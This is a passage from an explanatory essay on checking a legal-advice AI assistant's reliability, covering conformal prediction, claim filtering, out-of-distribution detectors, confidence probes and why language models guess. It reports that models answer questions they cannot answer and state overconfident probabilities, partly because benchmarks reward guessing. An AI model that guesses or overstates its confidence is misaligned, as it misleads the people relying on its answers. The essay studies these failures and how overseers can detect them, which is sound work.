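This guarantee is weaker than the limits on selective risk, which let the charity be 95% confident about the particular threshold it had chosen. The charity can get similar assurance here by accepting larger sets. If it takes the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th, the chance that the true hit rate is below 90% falls from 46% to 2.5%.

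### The size of the set as a sign of doubt

The adviser can see that the assistant has narrowed the answer to one option for tenant A, but only to three for tenant C. The adviser can also use a set to decide what to ask next. For tenant B, the obvious question is whether the landlord lives in the same home.

Whether harder cases get larger sets depends on the score; the guarantee does not ensure it. The simple score above gives the smallest sets on average, but these tend to miss the right answer too often in hard cases and include it more often than necessary in easy ones. A method called adaptive prediction sets uses a different score, the sum of the assistant's probabilities from the most likely option down to the right one. If the cut-off for this total were 93%, tenant A would still get one option, but tenant B would get three (70% + 20% + 6% = 96%) and tenant C four.

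The 90% guarantee is an average over all sets, so sets with only one option can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the assistant returns 600 single options, of which 84 are wrong, and 400 larger sets, of which 16 miss the right answer. Overall, the sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but the single options are wrong 14% of the time. An adviser who acts only on single options is doing selective classification and needs a limit on selective risk. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested the rule of acting only on single options with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate exceeded the target in at least 9 of 27 tests, though most of those tests also involved some form of distribution shift.

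A set also doesn't show which of its members is most credible. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, contrast such sets with calibrated probabilities, which a decision-maker can weigh directly against the consequences of being wrong. The charity could show the assistant's probabilities next to the set, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

### Guarantees for free text

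Most of the assistant's work is writing, and the possible answers to a writing request, such as a letter to a landlord, can't all be listed. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling instead. The model writes drafts one at a time. The procedure discards a draft if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an earlier one, and otherwise adds it to the set. Sampling stops when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough. In the paper's radiology example, the first two reports on a chest X-ray mention problems that the model has invented, but the third agrees with the radiologist, so a set that includes it is a hit.

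Quality, similarity and confidence each need a threshold. Quach and colleagues test many combinations of thresholds on the calibration set and correct for the number of tests, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv do when searching for a single threshold. Quach and colleagues can then be confident, at a level they choose, that at least a target share of new sets, such as 90%, will contain an acceptable draft.

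This is of limited use to someone without legal training. An adviser who gets five letters, at least one of which is probably sound, still has to choose among them. Quach and colleagues partly address this with a second procedure that picks out phrases or sentences likely to be correct on their own.

Mohri and Hashimoto took a different approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). They start with a single answer and remove doubtful claims until the rest meet a factuality target. One of their examples is a sentence with three claims about Abraham Lincoln, covering his birthplace, his job, and what he was best known for. The birthplace is wrong (Idaho instead of Kentucky), so removing that claim leaves a shorter, true sentence.

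To set the threshold, a language model first splits each checked answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and those at 0.6 and 0.3 are false. The lowest threshold that removes both false claims is just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.5. Repeating this for 99 checked answers gives 99 thresholds, and the 90th smallest becomes the threshold for new answers. By the same ranking argument as before, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims, counting any answers left empty.

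The filter can remove much of an answer. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied it to medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. With a 90% target and one of Mohri and Hashimoto's confidence scores, the filter kept only 24% of claims on average. A weighted combination of four scores raised this to 39%. When the question was how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter removed nearly the whole answer at the 90% target.

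Cherian and colleagues therefore let the target level vary. Their method chooses a level for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. For the shingles question, the level was 63%, and almost all of the text remained. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates of answers without false claims. The user gets a fuller answer and a warning, but at a level of 63%, more than a third of such answers will contain at least one false claim.

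As with Dong and Shinnou's thresholds, the guarantee depends on accurate marking. In the medical experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo itself judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also allows a language model to do this.

Removing a claim causes a further problem when other claims depend on it. If the filter deletes the statement that a tenant shares a home with the landlord but keeps the conclusion that she is a lodger, the conclusion loses its support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph that links each claim to the claims it rests on, and filters the graph so that the remaining claims still make sense as an argument. But *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access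 to the true links between claims, which may be unavailable in practice.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) aims to limit the chance that an answer is wrong given that the system has released it, which is closer to what an adviser wants. Its proof, however, assumes that a product of the system's scores equals the true probability that the output is correct. This gives up some of the original appeal of conformal prediction, which was that the guarantee held however bad the scores were.

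### An average over questions

The main objection to conformal prediction is that its guarantee, like the limits on selective risk, is an average over questions, while the adviser has one particular tenant to help. Suppose four-fifths of cases are routine, and the sets contain the right answer in 95% of them. The rest have some complication, such as a sublet, and there the hit rate is 70%. Then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 76% + 14% = 90%.

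The guarantee holds, but in three out of ten complicated cases the set does not contain the right answer. An adviser is also least likely to notice the omission in complicated cases.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower patients' blood pressure. Predicted ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe such overall guarantees as "personalized".

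Uneven hit rates occur in practice too. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, then filtered them by Mohri and Hashimoto's method, allowing up to three false claims in each. The share of filtered biographies that met this standard varied with the number of views the person's page received. The method did worse on people who were probably rare in the model's training data.

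### Why no method can promise 90% for every question

Ideally, the hit rate would be at least 90% for each question taken separately. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, a method for making numerical predictions can guarantee this only if its ranges are infinitely wide on average. The proof applies when the questions vary continuously, so that no exact question ever recurs.

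Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with a hit rate of at least 90% in every group that makes up at least, say, a fifth of cases. A crude way to guarantee this is to aim for 98% overall. Misses then make up at most 2% of all cases, so even if they all fell within the same fifth, they would be at most 10% of it. In general, to keep the error rate at or below α in every group with a share of at least δ, this method requires an overall error rate of at most α × δ.

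The crude way widens the ranges. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 98% range is about 41% wider than a 90% range. To guarantee a 90% hit rate in every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, the overall hit rate would have to be 99.9%, which makes the range twice as wide as a 90% range and requires at least 999 checked cases. Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better.

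The proof starts with the surprising cases, meaning the fifth of cases in which the right answer is least expected given the question. These cases are not a group in the required sense, because nobody can identify them from the questions alone. The proof then imagines a list of many millions of cases drawn from the same source. No two questions on the list are identical, so someone who knew the answers could write down exactly which questions have surprising ones. This makes the surprising cases on the list a group defined by their questions.

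The promise has to hold for every possible source of data, including the list itself, so the method must include the right answer in at least 90% of the surprising cases when the data come from the list. But a sample of 99 checked cases and one new question is extremely unlikely to contain the same case twice, so the method has no way to distinguish a sample from the list from one drawn from the original source. It must therefore do equally well on surprising cases from the original source. Its ranges have to be wide enough to include even very unlikely answers most of the time, which makes them about as wide as the crude method's.

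A method may still perform well in every group, but the theorem rules out proving this without assumptions about the data. A statistician who assumes that similar questions have similar answers can get closer to a question-specific guarantee by checking more cases. This assumption is doubtful in housing law, where a single fact can change the outcome.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

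The proof relies on a group nobody would choose, made up of individual questions picked for their odd answers. An overseer usually cares about a few groups that are easy to name, and the simplest remedy is to calibrate each one separately. If the solicitor had checked 1,000 cases, 150 of them about eviction, the cut-off for eviction would be the 136th smallest score among those 150.

Separate calibration works poorly for small or overlapping groups. If 12 of the eviction cases concerned lodgers, the cut-off for them would be the largest of 12 scores, so one unusual case could determine it. The true hit rate would also vary between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. A lodger facing eviction also belongs to two groups, which may have different cut-offs.

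*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) solves the problem of overlapping groups. It replaces the single cut-off with a sum of amounts, one for each group the question belongs to. Quantile regression chooses these amounts so that about 90% of the scores in each group fall below their cut-offs. The calculation must include the new question, because the proof holds only if the method treats it exactly like the checked ones. The new question's score is unknown, so the method tries possible values and includes an answer if that answer's score is no higher than the cut-off calculated with it.

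For every group G chosen in advance, the hit rate then satisfies

1 − α ≤ P(hit | question in G) ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × share of G).

The upper limit, which assumes scores without ties, restricts how far the hit rate can rise above 90%. A hit rate far above 90% means that the sets are larger than they need to be. With 1,000 checked cases and four groups, the hit rate for eviction (15% of cases) is at most 90% + 4/(1,001 × 0.15), or 92.7%. With 20 groups, one of which makes up only 1.2% of cases, the extra term for that group is 20/(1,001 × 0.012), or about 167 percentage points. A hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so this limit is of no use, and the sets for that group may list every option. Gibbs and colleagues also describe a randomised version that achieves exactly 90% in each group.

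In the biography experiment, Cherian and colleagues used this approach with groups based on page views. It met the target for both well-known and obscure people by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found in its own experiments that Gibbs and colleagues' method produced much larger sets than necessary, and attributed this partly to the method's stronger guarantee. Some newer methods for text, including the one in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), also drop the single cut-off.

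A handful of broad groups seems feasible for the charity, and eviction should be one of them. Someone still has to suspect in advance where the assistant is weak in order to choose the groups, and the adviser has to be able to assign each question to its groups before knowing the answer. The adviser can easily do this for eviction but can't do it for tenants who have left out a decisive fact, so the hit rate for those tenants could be far below 90% without anyone noticing.

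## Spotting unfamiliar questions: out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to find an assistant's weak spots without marked answers, even when nobody suspects them. It assumes that a system is competent near the data it learned from and unreliable far from them. A detector that flags questions unlike those data would then show where the system's competence ends. The charity could build one from past questions that no solicitor has looked at.

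Data from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*, and anything else is *out-of-distribution*. Suppose the assistant first sorts each message into deposits, repairs, rent or eviction. A deposit question in text-message spelling may look unlike the training examples, but it still has a correct label. Researchers call this a covariate shift. A complaint about a noisy neighbour is a semantic shift because none of the four labels fits, so the sorter is bound to get it wrong.

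### What the detectors compute

A neural classifier gives each label a raw score, or logit, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The simplest detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the highest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that familiar inputs tend to get a higher top probability than unfamiliar ones, although that probability is a poor measure of how likely the classifier is to be right. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the highest probability averaged 91%.

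One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If the sorter's scores for one message are 12, 4, 4 and 4, and for another 6, −2, −2 and −2, it is 99.9% confident about both, though the second message matched every topic less well. The energy score keeps this information. For raw scores f₁ to f_K, it is

−E(x) = log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K),

which comes to about 12 for the first message and 6 for the second. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared the two scores on an image classifier, with thresholds that let through 95% of familiar pictures. On average, 51% of foreign pictures also got through with softmax, and 33% with energy. Energy has a weakness of its own, since some labels get high raw scores whatever the input. *TriScore* (2026) therefore subtracts each label's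 average score before computing the energy.

Other detectors measure distance in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before the raw scores. The Mahalanobis distance from an input with representation z to the nearest class is

d² = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average representation of class c and Σ describes how representations usually vary around their class average. Dividing by the usual variation matters. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a message 2 units from the average has a d² of 1 in the first direction, which is ordinary, and 16 in the second, which is very unusual. A simpler version takes the distance to the nearest training examples.

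The last approach needs no labels. A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, and the detector flags any input with a low likelihood under that model.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROC of 0.95 for telling small pictures of objects from pictures of scenes is now mainly of historical interest. Newer tests use larger photographs and much stronger networks, and the results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar pictures differ from the familiar ones. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.99 on photographs of wild species for a nearest-neighbour detector using DINOv2, a large pre-trained network. On a set chosen to be closer to the familiar pictures, the AUROC was 0.87, and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 58% of unfamiliar ones.

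### When foreign data look more likely than familiar data

Likelihood can fail completely as a test for unfamiliar inputs, though it seems the most principled of these scores and Christopher Bishop proposed using it this way in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this failure in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model needs to encode each value in a picture, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 pictures took 3.46 bits and house numbers took 2.39. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

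The same thing happened with three kinds of generative model, and averaging five models together did not help. But a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Pictures of a single colour got the highest likelihoods of all.

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the other pictures, with about the same average but less variation. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density at x is a constant minus x²/2, so data with mean 0 and variance v have an average log-density of that constant minus v/2. Data that vary less therefore have a higher average log-density, even if they come from somewhere else. Fading pictures towards grey also raised their likelihood, which fits this explanation.

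The same bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, has its highest density at the centre. But nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, units away, because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. Samples therefore almost never fall near the point of highest likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. However, the method's success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

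*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models never generate the foreign pictures to which they assign high likelihood because probability is density times volume, and simple pictures occupy very little volume. Suppose a model puts 99.9% of its probability in a thin disc and 0.1% in a needle of the same thickness. If the thickness is a ten-thousandth of the disc's width, and the needle is as long as the disc is wide, the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that at the centre of the disc. Even so, only one sample in a thousand will land in the needle on average. The paper's detector therefore classes an input as familiar only if it has both a high likelihood and enough volume around it.

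Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not remove the problem, because density depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose the density of monthly rents is 0.001 per pound at £400 and 0.0005 per pound at £1,000, so that £1,000 looks more unusual. If the charity records the logarithm of the rent instead, each density is multiplied by the rent, which gives 0.4 and 0.5, and £400 now looks more unusual even though the tenants are the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of scale can even make every point equally dense, which defeats the typicality test too.

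The choice of representation also matters in practice. Ding and colleagues computed likelihoods from DINOv2's internal representation instead of pixels and matched the nearest-neighbour detector, with an average AUROC of 0.93. With a different network, the same method averaged only 0.64. Kim, Phee and Yoon (*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, 2026) tested likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, which have fewer and less correlated values than pictures. Likelihood had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.86. On numerical representations of text, which are closer to what the charity has, its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 across four datasets.

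### What a detector can learn from familiar examples alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses learning theory to examine whether a better method could avoid these failures in every setting. A learner sees only familiar examples and must produce a rule that flags unfamiliar ones. Let R_in be the share of familiar inputs that the rule wrongly flags, R_out the share of unfamiliar inputs that it lets through, and α the unknown share of inputs in use that are unfamiliar. (The full theory also counts mistakes in labelling the familiar inputs.) Detection is learnable if the learner's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as it sees more examples, whatever the unfamiliar data are.

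A necessary condition is that, for every α,

min[(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where each minimum is over the available rules. In words, a single rule must do as well on both kinds of input as the best specialist does on each. The right-hand side is usually zero, because a rule that never flags anything makes no errors on familiar inputs and a rule that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar ones.

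Overlap between the two sources breaks this condition. Take the message "My landlord wants me out by Friday, is that allowed?" It could come from a tenant in England, whose law the assistant has learned, or from one in Scotland, whose law it hasn't. Suppose a fifth of the messages from each country are ambiguous like this. If 10% of messages are Scottish, letting the ambiguous ones through causes errors on 2% of all messages, and flagging them causes errors on 18%. If 90% are Scottish, the figures are reversed. The English examples are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to choose between the two rules, however many it has.

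Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether unfamiliar inputs lie in those gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that restricting the learner to rules of limited flexibility, which would guarantee success in ordinary learning, does not guarantee success in detection.

Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection can be learned. For a standard type of neural network and sources that do not overlap, it can be learned exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. If instead only finitely many familiar sources are possible, it can be learned exactly when each of them has a single rule that comes close to the best result both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works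 universally.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) get more hopeful results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by using a weaker definition of learnability. The usual, uniform definition requires that a target accuracy determine in advance how many examples are enough for every source. Their non-uniform definition lets the number of examples depend on the source, as long as the learner eventually stops and succeeds.

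| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | impossible | impossible |
| A gap of known width between the sources | possible | possible if the familiar region has a limited size |
| A smooth density for either source | possible | possible if the familiar region has a limited size |
| A convex familiar region (no holes or dents) | impossible in two or more dimensions | impossible in two or more dimensions |
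| A convex familiar region and a familiar source with a density | possible | impossible |

If there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so that they always lie more than a distance τ apart, the learner can accept everything within τ of an example and flag the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill the familiar region. A larger region takes more examples to fill, so the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance only if the region's size is limited.

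Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have convenient properties like these. The charity's messages probably lack such properties, since changing one word, such as "tenant" to "lodger", can change the law that applies.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar questions would not tell the adviser which answers are wrong. Suppose one flags 150 of the 1,000 questions in the charity's file, and the solicitor's marks divide as follows:

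| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | 710, such as a routine deposit question | 140, such as a common eviction question answered with an out-of-date notice period |
| Unfamiliar question | 90, such as a deposit question in text-message spelling | 60, such as a dispute over a houseboat mooring |

The alarm is informative, because 40% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 16% of the others. But it misses 140 of the 200 errors, and 90 of the 150 answers it sends to the solicitor were already right.

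Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting outliers as separate problems, and the same score can be good at one and worse at the other. On film reviews, the highest softmax probability was better at detecting reviews from other sources (AUROC 0.94) than the classifier's errors (0.82). On newsgroup posts, it was better at detecting errors (0.89) than posts on new subjects (0.75).

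If Parliament changes the notice period for evictions, the assistant's answers about it will become wrong, but tenants will keep asking in the same words. Every detector described so far uses only the question as input, so none of them would flag the problem.

Treating novelty as error can also reduce accuracy. Developers sometimes train a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures, a technique called outlier exposure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar pictures, many of which it would otherwise have classified correctly.

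### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that most detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Softmax and energy scores measure how uncertain a model is about which of its trained labels applies, while distance scores measure how unusual its internal representation of the input is. Training does not require a classifier to learn features that separate its own classes from everything else, so its representation of a foreign input can closely resemble those of familiar ones.

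One of their classifiers learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. When they showed it dogs, the representations almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. To test how well any distance score could do, they trained a simple classifier on several networks' representations of both familiar and foreign pictures, which gave it information that no real detector has. It still could not fully separate the two. Even with representations from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, its error was over 5% on a hard set of foreign pictures.

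The same criticism applies to likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are proportional to p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar), and a generative model estimates only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign ones a bell curve around 2, both with variance 1. The values −1 and 1 are equally likely under the familiar curve, but the odds of being foreign are about 55 times higher for 1.

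The obvious fix is to include examples of unfamiliar inputs in training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that energy-based training with such examples has the same ideal solution as a classifier that separates them from the familiar data. This does test whether an input is unfamiliar, but it only works for unfamiliar inputs similar to the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice.

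Detectors don't have to be perfect to be useful. Garov and Chaudhuri think they work reasonably well in practice, and Li and colleagues agree that training on more varied data generally improves them. A few months earlier, Ding and colleagues argued that likelihood is sound if the representation is good. But detectors can still miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, such as dogs that look like cats, and the overseer can't know in advance which inputs a detector will miss.

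Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a softmax score flags a familiar picture that shows several objects at once. This part of their criticism matters less than it seems for an overseer, who would want to know that the classifier may well get such a picture wrong. Uncertainty between known labels is more relevant to the overseer's question than novelty is. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs remain dangerous, and both kinds of score can fail together there.

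### What counts as familiar to a language model

Somebody can usually inspect the data used to train an image classifier. A large language model is trained on much of the web, and the charity cannot inspect the training data behind its assistant. The company that supplies the assistant probably cannot either. This makes it unclear what "in distribution" should mean for a language model.

If "familiar" means that a question's text resembles the training text, almost any message in ordinary English qualifies, and a detector would hardly ever flag one. Li and colleagues found something similar with BART, an older and much smaller language model. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 96% accuracy, and set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs. More than 95% of the pairs from a second dataset also passed, so the detector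 did no better than flagging one pair in twenty at random. The task in that dataset is the same, so BART could still have judged many of the pairs correctly. But 92% of the pairs from a third dataset also passed, and the task there is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, for which BART's labels make no sense.

"In distribution" could instead mean that the training data covered the subject well. This is closer to what an adviser wants to know, but outsiders have to estimate coverage indirectly. Cherian and colleagues, for instance, used the number of views a person's Wikipedia page received, and other researchers look for signs inside the model that it recognises a name. Coverage is also an imperfect guide to accuracy, since the web contains a lot of housing advice that is out of date or written for another country.

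Two studies from 2026 use methods that don't need the training data. Seegmiller and Preum compare chatbot prompts with one another. Phillips and colleagues use a correctness probe that predicts errors directly instead of measuring novelty, though it needs answers marked right or wrong.

The charity could also compare each new question with those in its own file. It would set aside 99 of the 1,000 questions, measure how far each lies from its nearest neighbour among the other 901, and use the 95th smallest distance as the alarm threshold. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, a new question from the same stream would set off the alarm at most 5% of the time. An alarm would mean that the solicitor's marks are little help in judging whether the assistant can answer this question, though it may still be able to.

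The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. The number of unfamiliar questions the alarm would catch depends on what they look like, which nobody can tell from the file. A Scottish tenant's question about whether her landlord can make her leave by Friday would probably not set off the alarm, so the adviser still has to ask where she lives.

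## Asking the system what it does not know

The strongest argument for asking the system itself is that it has more information than an out-of-distribution detector, which usually sees only the question. When the assistant drafts a reply about a houseboat mooring, for example, it may draw on something it learned about moorings or merely produce plausible words, and the two could leave different traces in its calculations. Test results describe a whole kind of question, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. So if the model learned an obscure rule from a single web page, only its internal workings could reveal that it can answer a question about that rule.

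A solicitor can usually tell at once whether she has handled a mooring dispute, while a colleague would have to guess. If language models have similar inside information about themselves, they should predict their own successes and failures better than an outsider could from the same evidence.

### How to get a confidence signal from a model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. Long answers get low probabilities just because they contain more tokens, so researchers often use the average or the lowest token probability instead.

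The probability a model gives an answer measures its confidence in a particular wording. If a tenant asks how much notice she should get, the model may divide its probability between "two months", "2 months" and "at least two months", so each looks doubtful even though they agree. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints charts of GPT-4's probabilities for such letters. The probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, but less so after reinforcement learning.

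Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the wording problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by making the judgement multiple-choice. The model first writes an answer. The researchers then show it the question and that answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to A is called P(True). Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question made P(True) more accurate.

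Their other signal, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is computed before the model answers. They had the model attempt each training question many times, and trained an extra output to predict how often it would be right. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant document. But after training on one kind of question, it was poorly calibrated on others. With a signal like P(IK), the charity could send a question straight to the solicitor without first having the system draft an answer, which P(True) requires.

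The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on average. They also devised a test in which the true probabilities are known. A model guesses how long a person of a given age and sex will live, then states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the actual chance. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated an average chance of 53.5% against an actual 54.2%, while six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. The reasoning models did well, but the test measures whether a model can judge how unpredictable lifespans are, which is different from judging the gaps in its own knowledge.

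Semantic entropy, which several of the filters described earlier used as their score, instead compares repeated answers to the same question. It takes three steps:

1. Sample, say, ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model usually judges.
3. Compute −Σ p × ln(p), where p is the share of answers in each group.

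Suppose that of ten sampled answers, six mean two months, three mean four weeks and one means six months. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. If the method didn't group answers by meaning, it would treat "two months" and "2 months", with three answers each, as different, and the entropy would rise to 1.31 although the model's advice was the same. Sampling can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time.

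The last kind of signal comes from inside the model. A correctness probe, like the one Phillips and colleagues combined with entropy, typically takes the numbers z from one of the model's internal layers and computes

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b)),

where training on marked answers sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe can pick up a sign of doubt that never reaches the model's text.

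*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group of internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress this group. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activated them, so the model answered, but it declined when given the made-up name Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

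This finding supports the case for inside information, but the mechanism responds to familiarity rather than knowledge. It can misfire when a model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. An assistant might likewise recognise the title of a housing Act and invent its contents.

Not every overseer can use all these signals. Using a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, and token probabilities are available only if the supplier provides them. The charity rents its assistant, so it may have to rely on the assistant's stated confidence and on asking the same question several times.

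### Comparing the signals, and training a better one

Yang and colleagues compared how well several signals predicted which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B, a small model, could solve. They measured this by macro F1, which averages performance on solvable and unsolvable problems and is 1 for perfect predictions. Signals based on the problem alone scored at most 0.57. Signals based on the model's answers did much better. The lowest token probability in one answer scored 0.76, agreement between five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy 0.75, so the more elaborate signals hardly improved on token probability.

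They then trained the model to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or hand it over. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions reached 0.80 and used about 151 tokens per problem. Unlike the crude training method mentioned earlier, it left the model's mathematical ability intact.

An overseer should check a model's individual decisions about which problems to attempt, not just how many it attempts. After training with one of the less successful methods, the model offered to solve 82.4% of problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions to offer or decline were right, so it would have done better by offering to solve every problem, which would have been right 81.8% of the time.

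Across six models, reinforcement learning also scored lower in science (0.57 to 0.69) than in mathematics (0.75 to 0.89). Housing advice depends heavily on recalling particular rules, so the science results are probably the better guide for the charity.

### Why models learn to guess

Models often answer questions they don't know the answer to, which is puzzling if they contain signs of their own ignorance. Kalai and colleagues trace this behavior to both stages of training.

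In the first stage, a model learns to produce text like its training data, and some facts in those data follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. Kalai and colleagues connect this to the easier-looking task of sorting statements into valid and false ones. A language model can do that sorting if it treats statements to which it gives a high probability as valid. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore have to be good at the sorting, and they prove that, roughly,

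share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly,

for a test with equal numbers of valid and false statements. If no method can sort birthdays with fewer than 10% errors, the model will get at least about 20% of them wrong.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a more concrete estimate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are the only mention of that person's birthday. Under an old statistical rule from Alan Turing, this share estimates the chance that the next mention concerns someone new. About 20% of birthday questions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and Kalai and colleagues show that the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

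These limits assume that the model is calibrated to its training text in a weak sense. They would not apply to a system that looks up answers in a database and replies "I don't know" when it finds none. Later training could make a language model behave more like this, but the tests that developers use to measure progress discourage it.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right, and scores 70. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

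Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and set the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses some amount L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

A model should be indifferent between answering and declining when p equals t. Setting t − (1 − t) × L = 0 gives

L = t / (1 − t).

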